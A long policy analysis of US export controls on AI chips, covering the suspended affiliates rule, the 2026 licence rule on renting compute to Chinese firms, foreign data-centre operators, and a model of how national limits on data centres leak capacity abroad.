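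If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 20%, the firm is covered even though neither has control. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of firm X, and X owns half of firm Y, both are covered, although the listed company's economic share in Y is only a quarter. But a firm is outside the rule if its only listed owner holds 49%.

The rule was in force for less than six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and estimated that this would reduce licence applications by 245. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, after which the rule will return unless BIS acts again. The extension gives no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents it as part of the trade truce between the two countries.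 If so, Washington is using the reach of its export law to bargain over trade.

For AI chips, the suspension makes little difference when the listed owner is Chinese, because the headquarters test already covers its subsidiaries. It matters more when the listed company is based elsewhere, such as Megaspeed in Singapore. For now, the Entity List restrictions do not apply to any Megaspeed subsidiary that Commerce did not name in November 2026. The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia fills much of that gap, but it would not cover a subsidiary in, say, Japan.

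### Rules on a government's own companies

A government can more easily oversee AI developers from its own country, because the parent company is based there. It still has to decide whether "the company" includes foreign subsidiaries.

In September 2024, BIS proposed reporting rules to carry out Executive Order 14110. American developers would have had to report every quarter on any training run of more than 10^26 operations and any large cluster they acquired, developed or came to possess. A cluster would have counted as large if it had fast internal networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, about the 16-bit speed of 40,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. The rules would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law "including foreign branches", and anyone located in the United States.

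The reporting duty depended on who was acting, wherever the chips were. A Californian company that trained a model in Malaysia would have had to report it, whether it worked from its head office or through a Malaysian branch. But a Malaysian subsidiary is organised under Malaysian law, and the definition did not mention foreign subsidiaries. BIS could have argued that the parent was conducting the training if the parent's engineers in California ran it, though that argument would have been much weaker if the subsidiary employed the engineers and signed the contracts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had made the proposal final, so no developer tested this gap.

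The US Treasury avoided the same gap in its rules on outbound investment, which took effect on January 2, 2025. They restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain chips, quantum technologies and AI systems. They also cover investments by "controlled foreign entities", which include foreign companies in which an American holds more than half of the voting power. The American parent must take all reasonable steps to prevent such a company from making an investment that the parent could not lawfully make, and must notify the Treasury of certain other investments the company makes.

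Holding the parent company liable for its foreign subsidiary's conduct is the better model for compute. The subsidiary remains a foreign company and receives no American order, while the liability falls on the parent, which has offices, bank accounts and directors in the United States. If BIS had used this model in its reporting proposal, a developer could not have avoided reporting by putting a training run in a subsidiary's name. It could still have avoided reporting by owning no more than half of the subsidiary and giving up formal control, but few developers would want to do that with their most valuable models.

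### How many foreign data centres have American operators

A government can also regulate a data centre abroad through the company that operates it. If an American cloud company runs a site in Norway, the US government could require the company to keep records on its customers there or to refuse to serve some of them. How useful this would be depends on how much of the world's capacity American companies operate.

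Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. During 2024, they searched for projects in 193 countries and found some in 123. They used the AI search tool Perplexity, then ordinary searches where it returned nothing clear, and researchers checked every entry by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity, which most projects do not disclose.

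| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies thus operate a minority of the projects, but those projects account for about half of the investment. Another estimate puts 54% of the world's data-centre capacity inside the United States. From these figures, Richardson and colleagues calculate that the US government could have a basis for regulating 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%, of global capacity. Their figure for AI data centres is 80%.

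The unknown operators make these figures very uncertain. The figure stays at 76% if American companies run none of the 36% with no known operator, and rises to 93% if they run all of it. It could also be lower than 76%, because China discloses little about its data centres and the sample probably misses many of them. The searches also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the data-centre construction in South-East Asia in 2025 and 2026.

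Jurisdiction over an operator is also less useful in some data centres than in others. The study's starting list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly leases space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix could cut those customers off but could report little about their computing.

Rules based on a chip's origin reach further than rules based on the operator's nationality. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project whose GPUs they could identify used at least some American designs. But export controls work best when chips are sold, while an operator can act on chips installed years ago. The two kinds of rule are therefore complementary, and they expect rules based on the operator's nationality to become more important if other countries learn to make advanced chips without American technology.

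The same figures give other governments reason for concern. A country may subsidise a data centre to control its own computing, then find that the operator is also subject to US law. Both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data held abroad.

### Hidden owners and hostile courts

All these tests work only if someone can find out who owns a company. The November 2026 rule requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers. They have to rely on company registers, what the customer tells them and documents from other countries. If the shares belong to a holding company in a place with no public register, or to a person who holds them for somebody else, even an honest exporter may find nothing. Records in China are even harder to get, because China's Data Security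 Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

The exporter's one advantage is that it can refuse to sell until the customer proves who owns it. It loses that leverage on delivery, so the best time to establish this is before the chips ship. A licence application gives officials a reason to ask about ownership at that stage.

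Minority stakes are a problem even when they are publicly known. DayOne, the Singapore data-centre company that relies heavily on ByteDance, began as the international arm of GDS, a Shanghai company. After outside investors bought in, GDS held a little over a third of the shares at the start of 2025. A stake of that size can bring board seats and considerable influence, but it does not clearly make GDS DayOne's ultimate parent. A lower ownership threshold would cover more such companies, but also many in which the Chinese investor has no say.

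The host country's courts can also have a subsidiary complete a sale that the parent company's government has forbidden. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered the American vehicle maker Fruehauf to have its French subsidiary cancel a sale of trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and the court appointed a temporary administrator, who carried out the contract. In 1982, when the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and users of American technology from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told companies to honour their contracts. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite the American ban. The United States lifted the pipeline measures that November.

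The United States is in a stronger position with AI chips than it was in either dispute, as long as it acts before delivery. The French and Dutch companies already had the goods or could make them. A Malaysian court can order a local subsidiary to perform its contracts, but it cannot make an American designer or a Taiwanese factory send the chips. Once the chips are in Malaysia, Washington is in the same position as in 1965 and needs the help of the operator or the Malaysian government to have them switched off.

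## Can a government control who rents chips in another country?

A government can control who rents chips abroad if it controls the supply of the chips and can hold suppliers responsible for how customers use them. The United States has been trying this since November 19, 2026. A cloud company almost anywhere now needs an American licence to give Chinese companies access to more than a few hundred leading chips. The rule disrupted billions of dollars of business in its first two weeks. It works better for stopping large new clusters than for finding small ones, and it does not cover chips inside the United States.

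### Why export law left rental alone

Export law controls goods and technology that cross borders. A rented chip stays in its data centre, so renting it to a foreigner did not count as an export.

The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity through a grid or cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software, which a foreigner could use on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

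This mattered little until cloud companies had large numbers of AI chips to rent.

### Earlier attempts to reach the user

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who each foreign customer was, record how the customer paid, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The proposal would have let the Commerce Department bar particular customers or countries.

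BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 then removed the basis for the training reports, although the customer checks also relied on an older order about cyberattacks. Even if finalized, the proposal would have done little about the largest deals, because it covered American cloud companies and their resellers, while ByteDance and Tencent were renting from Asian companies that owned the chips.

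The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control. The bill does not ban any rentals, but the department could require licences for them. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It had not become law by December 4, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it among pending legislation. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

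In January 2026, BIS also put conditions on remote use into its new licensing terms for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Applicants must list remote users with Chinese or certain other foreign ties. If the recipient is a cloud company, the applicant must also verify that nobody will transfer model weights (a trained model's internal numbers) to a user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Military users and companies on the Entity List must not get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

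These terms applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same H200s for its own data centre in Johor, Malaysia, still faced a presumption of denial, so on paper it could get them more easily in Shanghai. Baker McKenzie links the relaxation to a 25% duty on chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers, which would explain the difference. The terms did not cover Chinese companies that rented faster chips from another owner in Johor.

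### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule

The new rule requires a licence to ship chips, or to transfer them within a country, when the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of computing. It treats companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo the same way as Chinese ones. It does not treat every rental as an export.

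Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 1,000 Blackwell Ultra chips for a data centre in Osaka and plans to rent them to a Chinese AI developer. Before November 19, it could buy them without a licence. Now the exporter needs one if it has "knowledge" of the plan. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so an exporter cannot protect itself by asking no questions. When a small company orders many times more hardware than it owns, as Aolani did for ByteDance, the seller has an obvious reason to ask who will use it.

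The headquarters test now applies to the data centre's customers as well as to the buyer of the chips, so it covers renting chips by contract, which the older test missed. The Osaka company passes the test, but its customer does not. A Singaporean subsidiary of the customer would also fail because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

The rule also covers indirect access, so going through a reseller should not avoid it. In Megaspeed's case, an exporter who looked only at the company receiving the chips could easily have missed Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals during 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often in them, with agreements for Blackwell systems and for capacity through 2028. The records also include about $300 million of cloud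 agreements between Megaspeed's own Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries. The $13.3 billion includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it does not measure how much computing anyone bought.

A supplier also cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of controlled American content. Under what Morrison Foerster calls a "see-through" provision, a covered chip stays covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

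BIS reviews applications case by case, so the Osaka company may still get its chips. The rule gives officials discretion over rental, and they could use it to refuse nearly all applications or to approve many of them.

### How many chips are 12,000,000 TPP?

A licence is required once Chinese companies have access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing that limit by a chip's TPP rating gives the number of those chips needed to reach it.

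| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Fastest chip eligible for case-by-case export to China | Just under 21,000 | About 570 |
| B200 | About 40,000 | About 300 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 200 |

A customer renting 72-chip Blackwell Ultra racks would exceed the limit with the third rack. The Osaka order is five times the limit, and ByteDance's 36,000-chip cluster in Malaysia would be about 120 times the limit if its chips were B200s.

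This is far stricter than Nvidia's own cap on its cloud partners' Chinese business, which was 49% of revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. A company with 100,000 chips could have stayed within that cap while renting nearly half of them to Chinese customers.

The limit still allows serious work. With 750 H200s, just under the limit, a company could repeat the disclosed training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. That is too slow to keep up with the frontier, but 750 chips are plenty for adjusting an existing model or running experiments.

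The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The firm regards the adding together of sites as one of the main issues for industry to raise before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

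### Chips that are already abroad

Export controls usually lose most of their effect after delivery, so the rule also covers later changes of use. If the Osaka company first rents its chips to Japanese universities and then gives a Chinese developer access above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, even though the servers stay where they are. US export law allows this because it already counts a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer. The data centre's owner or operator may be the one who needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

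Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". The legal basis may explain this unusual penalty. If an operator began serving a Chinese customer in 2025 and carries on, it is hard to identify a new change of use that needs a licence. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable.

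The threat of losing future chip supplies is strong against a cloud company that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker against one that is content to run its existing hardware until it wears out. The US Commerce Department could put the second company on the Entity List, but someone would still have to persuade that company to cut off its Chinese customer.

### Recommender systems and the five countries

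The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social-media users. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be large, because ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese users of offshore chips, run huge businesses that depend on recommendations.

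The use of rented chips is also hard to check, because the same chips can train a video recommender during the day and a language model at night. A cloud company cannot see what data goes into a customer's model, so it may have to rely largely on the customer's word, unless the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes closer inspection a condition of using the exemption.

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even when no Chinese customer is involved. American-headquartered companies are exempt on condition that they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). They still need a licence to provide Chinese customers with computing above the limit. Otherwise ByteDance could replace a Malaysian supplier with an American one.

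Officials can ask about an operator's customers before the chips leave for these five countries, but for Japan or Norway they depend on the exporter to notice a Chinese customer and apply for a licence. This difference could encourage Chinese companies to look for capacity outside the five countries, as Moonshot was already doing in Europe. BIS can add countries to the list, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under export law.

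### What happened in the first weeks

Suppliers reacted before BIS had time to enforce much. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship existing orders. Banks paused loans for related data-centre projects.

Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, cites a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s, a version of Blackwell Ultra. Two of CNBC's sources said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, attributed the surge in offers directly to the rule. Data centres in Asia were also offering spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices had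 dipped.

At first, a successful denial policy would cut Chinese companies off from chips, which others would then buy or rent at slightly lower prices. The policy would do little to reduce the world's AI computing, but that was never its purpose.

*SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm's findings, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the $80,000 a chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, that would cover about 157,000 chips, or nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents if they were B200s. This is more than a third of Zakaria's median estimate of all the capacity Chinese companies rented abroad. The comparison probably exaggerates the loss to China, because the $12.58 billion may include customers from other countries and deals that will go ahead once BIS grants licences.

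It is too early to tell how much computing Chinese companies have lost. The halted shipments affect future capacity, and existing suppliers have until February to apply for licences. Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List affects its purchases more immediately, but does not switch off chips the company already has.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group has modelled two directions US policy could take. It measures the gap between US and Chinese computing capacity by dividing the capacity installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese companies, including what they use abroad.

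In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power but channels the business through the large US cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress stop remote access and smuggling and withdraw H200 export licences. Each scenario has two versions, depending on whether China succeeds in quickly expanding its own chip production.

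| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Stricter controls make a large difference by 2027, when China will have had little time to respond. By 2030, Chinese chip production matters at least as much as American enforcement. With strict controls, strong Chinese production cuts the gap from 17 times to 5 times.

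The enforcement scenario combines three policies, so its figures do not show what the rental rule would achieve alone. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two scenarios is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep the government from committing to either. It also argues that both policies require the United States to stop smuggling and unregulated rental. Chinese companies that can rent chips freely in Malaysia have little reason to accept US terms for renting from American cloud companies.

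### What the rule is likely to miss

Small rentals spread across many operators are the easiest to miss. A Chinese company could rent 150 chips from each of a hundred unrelated operators, 15,000 in total, while each operator stayed below the limit and knew nothing about the other rentals. If the company connected the sites itself, they might count as linked, but no single operator would know enough to report it.

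Scattered chips would be nearly useless for training a large model, but much more useful for inference. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would put them at a real disadvantage, since they lack the best training chips at home, but running inference overseas would still free domestic chips for training.

Enforcement is a bigger problem with large clusters. A rental contract creates no customs record, and an operator can change who uses a server without anyone outside the building noticing. BIS generally needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a data centre abroad. It threatens countries that tolerate evasion partly to get their governments to enforce the rules. This could work in Malaysia or Singapore because their data-centre industries depend on American chips.

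Political will is just as uncertain as capacity. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then delayed listing the company for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. BIS, which must enforce the new rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. That could mean that the White House backs the rule more strongly, or that BIS will enforce it without much enthusiasm.

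Tighter rental controls could also increase smuggling, because operators who have lost their Chinese customers now have chips to sell. Stan reports that traders in Shenzhen were still offering B300 servers after the rule took effect. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, as an H100 does with its share of the server and cooling, that would be about 1.1 million chips, more than twice Zakaria's median estimate for smuggling.

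Public evidence on chip smuggling is inexact. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. These figures include ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for machines that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many contained AI chips. For the US government, a smuggled chip is worse than a rented one because no foreign operator can later cut off the user. A rental ban with weak controls on smuggling could therefore leave the United States with less influence over some of the same chips.

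The law itself has a gap for data centres inside the United States. The rule applies only when there is an export or a transfer within a foreign country, and installing chips in Texas involves neither. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would allow the government to control this remote use.

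The gap is less dangerous than it sounds, because American officials can get a court order for a data centre in Texas and shut it down if necessary. If the rule led Chinese companies to move their computing there, they would have more computing power than the strictest policy intends, but the US government would have more control over it than it would anywhere else. Rhodium's transactional scenario involves much the same trade-off.

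### Whether Huawei can replace the rented chips

Chinese companies could also respond by using more chips made in China, mainly by Huawei. Zakaria's median estimate for rented capacity is just over a million H100-equivalents. David Feith, in a paper published by the Hudson Institute, writes that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Replacing the rented capacity would therefore take more than a million of Huawei's newest chips.

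The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assesses Huawei's prospects using production figures it considers very aggressive: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. More than half of the 2026 output would have to replace rented chips, leaving much less for the growth Chinese companies want. Even at those volumes, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much total AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls while Huawei's output rises because Nvidia is selling more chips and improving them faster.

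Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per unit of energy. Large training runs at Horinger may still be possible, but the gap suggests that Chinese developers cannot quickly replace the clusters they were using in South-East Asia.

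Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other critics argue that tighter controls will push China towards self-reliance. ByteDance has little reason to accept slower Chinese chips and rewrite its software for them while it can rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If it lost that option, its money would go to Huawei, which could use the revenue and the experience of serving a demanding customer to improve. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis similarly predicting that the restrictions will help China win in the long run, unless AI has some decisive effect sooner.

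The reply is that Huawei's problem is production. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is stuck with an older manufacturing process because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the necessary equipment. More orders for Huawei's chips would not get SMIC that equipment. ICLE, which does not take a side, observes that some sceptics of chip controls favour tighter controls on equipment for this reason. Beijing was also pursuing self-reliance before the rental rule, and has been willing to go without some American chips to achieve it.

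This reply is convincing for the next two or three years, but less so after that. More revenue could help Chinese companies develop their own equipment, and Huawei can improve its software and the networks between its chips without a better factory. If the objection is entirely right, and strict controls turn weak Chinese chip production into strong production, then by Rhodium's figures the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the transactional policy with weak Chinese production. The United States would have had a much larger lead before then, but China would enter the 2030s with a chip industry that American export law could no longer reach.

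## If one country hosts less computing, does the world have less?

When one country hosts less computing, the world usually has less too, but the global drop is smaller than the national one because part of the lost capacity moves abroad. A country that hosts most of the world's AI compute can still have a lasting effect on the global total, while a small host mostly changes where the chips are. Moving capacity also takes time because foreign sites need power, and in late 2026 developers are short of both power and chips.

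### The argument from global demand

Opponents of national limits on data centres often argue that demand for AI is global, so a limit in one country only moves the computing elsewhere.

AI services can come from almost anywhere. A chatbot gives the same answer from Ohio as from Abu Dhabi, and most users would not notice the extra delay. If a government limits computing capacity at home, its residents can buy the service from a foreign site, and their payments help that site expand.

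The second is that the seller of a scarce chip can always find another buyer. The number of AI chips in use worldwide then depends on how many the factories make, and a limit on data centres in one country does not change that.

If both claims hold, a national limit on construction changes only where the computing happens. *Resolved*, an essay for student debaters about a proposed American moratorium, describes a rejected project moving to the next county, then the next state, and finally to the Gulf or Asia. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) also predicted that a federal ban would push investment overseas.

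Nvidia's recent sales support the claim about chips. The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia stopped making H200s for China and gave the factory capacity to its newest generation, Vera Rubin. *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"…메모리 병목에도 AI 수요 자신* (권 and 황, 2026) reports that H200 sales to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to July 2026. Even so, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the next quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. On December 1, less than two weeks after the new US rental rule took effect, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026).

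US licensing policy rests on the same reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that anyone exporting H200s to China has to show that the sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. That condition makes sense only if a chip sold to one buyer leaves one fewer for others. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) says explicitly that extra Chinese demand competes with Nvidia's existing customers.

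The claim about services needs more qualification, because some work has to stay in the country. *Resolved* lists delay, laws on where data may be stored, and national security among the reasons. Some new data centres abroad also don't displace domestic ones. The essay cites a Foreign Policy argument that data centres in the Gulf add to the total because American grids and capital are already stretched. A site in Abu Dhabi that a developer would have built anyway does not count as leakage.

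### The leakage rate

The leakage rate, L, is the increase in capacity abroad that a limit causes, divided by the reduction at home. If a limit removes 100 megawatts at home and causes developers to build 40 abroad, L is 0.4.

A simple market model shows what L depends on. Let Q be the world's computing capacity and f the share of it that is abroad. A government removes an amount R at home, which raises the world price of computing by a small proportion, x. This has two effects:

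- Foreign owners add capacity. The elasticity of foreign supply, e_s, is the percentage by which they expand for each 1% rise in price, so they add e_s·x·f·Q.
- Buyers use less. The elasticity of demand has the size e_d, the percentage by which they cut back for each 1% rise in price, so they give up e_d·x·Q.

The amount removed at home has to equal what foreign owners add plus what buyers give up:

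R = e_s·x·f·Q + e_d·x·Q

Dividing the foreign increase by R cancels x and Q:

L = e_s·f / (e_s·f + e_d)

Leakage is therefore high when much of the world's capacity is already abroad, when foreign owners can expand easily, and when buyers are reluctant to use less computing.

Suppose foreign countries host 30% of the world's computing capacity (f = 0.3), the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 (e_d = 0.5), and the home government removes a tenth of the world's capacity. If the price elasticity of foreign supply (e_s) is 1, the share of the removed capacity that is replaced abroad (L) is 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. The price of computing rises by 12.5%, and the world ends up with about 6% less computing. If e_s is 4, L is 1.2 / 1.7, or about 0.71. The price then rises by only about 6%, and the world ends up with about 3% less computing.

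In this illustration, the foreign share is close to the measured US share, but the two elasticities are assumptions chosen to show how much the answer can vary.

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on trading AI services as a commodity, describes how sensitive different users are to price, without giving figures. It describes independent developers who build prototypes as very sensitive, users of consumer chatbots as moderately sensitive, and businesses that have built AI into their software as less so. It ranks self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as the least sensitive because they need answers continuously. If AI becomes more essential to its users, e_d will fall and leakage will rise. Halving e_d to 0.25 raises the two results above from 0.38 to 0.55 and from 0.71 to 0.83.

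The paper covers inference but not demand for training. Developers racing each other may pay almost any price for a training cluster, which would lower e_d further.

### Who hosts the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, largely from customs records, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. So f is about 0.28 for an American limit.

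Epoch AI's estimate is similar, putting the American share of GPU clusters at about three-quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15%. Such counts include only clusters that researchers know about, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total, so the customs figures are probably the better guide. Richardson and colleagues' figure for the American share, 54%, is lower because it covers data centres in general.

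The share of the world's compute outside the United States may not change much soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have around 15% in 2031, Europe 5%, and other countries 11%, which would leave the United States with 69%.

China's share should arguably not count as foreign capacity that can expand, because US export law would keep the best chips freed by an American limit out of China. Without China, the foreign share that can respond is about 0.18. For a small host, the foreign share is large, since nearly all the world's capacity is already abroad. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts the European Union's share below 5%.

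| Who imposes the limit | f | L if e_s = 1 | L if e_s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country with 70% of world capacity | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| The United States, if China cannot expand in response | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| A country or bloc with 5% of world capacity | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

All three rows use e_d = 0.5. The model gives no single leakage rate for AI compute, because the same policy leaks far more from Europe than from the United States. The argument that a national limit would be pointless is therefore much stronger for Europe.

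### When chips or power run short

The formula assumes that the price of computing rises until supply matches demand, and that foreign owners respond by building more. This is a poor description of 2026, when buyers were waiting for chips and data-centre operators for electricity.

Suppose chip output limits how much computing the world can install. Factories make 10 million chips a year, and a domestic limit stops companies from installing 1 million of them at home. If foreign sites have room, those chips go abroad and the world still gets 10 million. L is close to 1 whatever the elasticities are, and the price hardly has to rise, because buyers abroad were already waiting for chips.

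Now suppose power is the bottleneck. Chips are plentiful, but every data-centre hall with electricity is full, at home and abroad. If a limit at home shuts out a million chips, no foreign site has the spare power to run them, so L starts at 0 and rises only as foreign sites get power.

In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that chip wafers, high-bandwidth memory and data-centre power were all scarce and would remain so until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028, according to *英伟达：AI算力供给短缺格局至少延续至2028财年末* (每日经济新闻, 2026). *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company's growth forecast for that fiscal year reflected the supply it could secure. Nvidia has since raised the forecast to about 75%.

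Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, reports that Nvidia can supply only 70% of the chips customers want. Unmet orders would then equal 43% of everything Nvidia ships, far more than most national limits could free up. The 70% figure may have been confused with a forecast of 70% growth from the same week, so it is safer to rely only on the general point that many orders are waiting.

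The next buyer in that queue could easily be outside the United States. Large cloud companies accounted for $48.7 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue in the three months to July. Most of the rest came from a group that includes smaller AI clouds and businesses. Nvidia says governments' own AI projects and regional cloud companies are among its fastest-growing customers.

When chips and power are both scarce, leakage in the first year or two depends on how many foreign sites have power but no chips. Displaced chips can go to those sites immediately, but not to sites still waiting for a grid connection.

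The effect of a limit also depends on how much computing it removes. If Britain stopped adding AI chips, the supply available to other countries would barely increase. If the United States stopped, no group of countries could absorb its share quickly. The rest of the world would have to install about 3.6 times as many new chips as it does now to keep the total unchanged, or five times as many if China took no more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

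A large host that limits construction for years could also cause a lasting fall in chip output, because chipmakers may expect fewer sales and build fewer factories. Nvidia's contracts make any such fall slow. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, and 권 and 황 report that most of the increase will secure memory over several years. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that they had reached $390 billion by late October. These commitments give Nvidia a strong reason to make the chips and sell them to any buyer with somewhere to install them.

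### How quickly foreign sites could take over

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a large data centre takes to get from project approval to running its first chips. The United Arab Emirates is fastest at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42, and most of the ten countries they studied take two to three years. These figures leave out early planning and about a year of building up to full capacity. A typical foreign project that started in response to a limit would therefore need three to four years to replace the capacity the home country gave up. Projects already under way could install chips much sooner.

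Individual cases vary even more. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months. In Mumbai, the American company Colt took six years from buying the land to opening a 100-megawatt data centre.

Grid connections cause much of the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list queues of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and northern Virginia, and under three in Malaysia. These queues may look worse than they are, because developers often apply to several utilities for the same project. *Resolved* cites one former Google engineer's estimate that speculative requests outnumber real data centres by five or ten to one.

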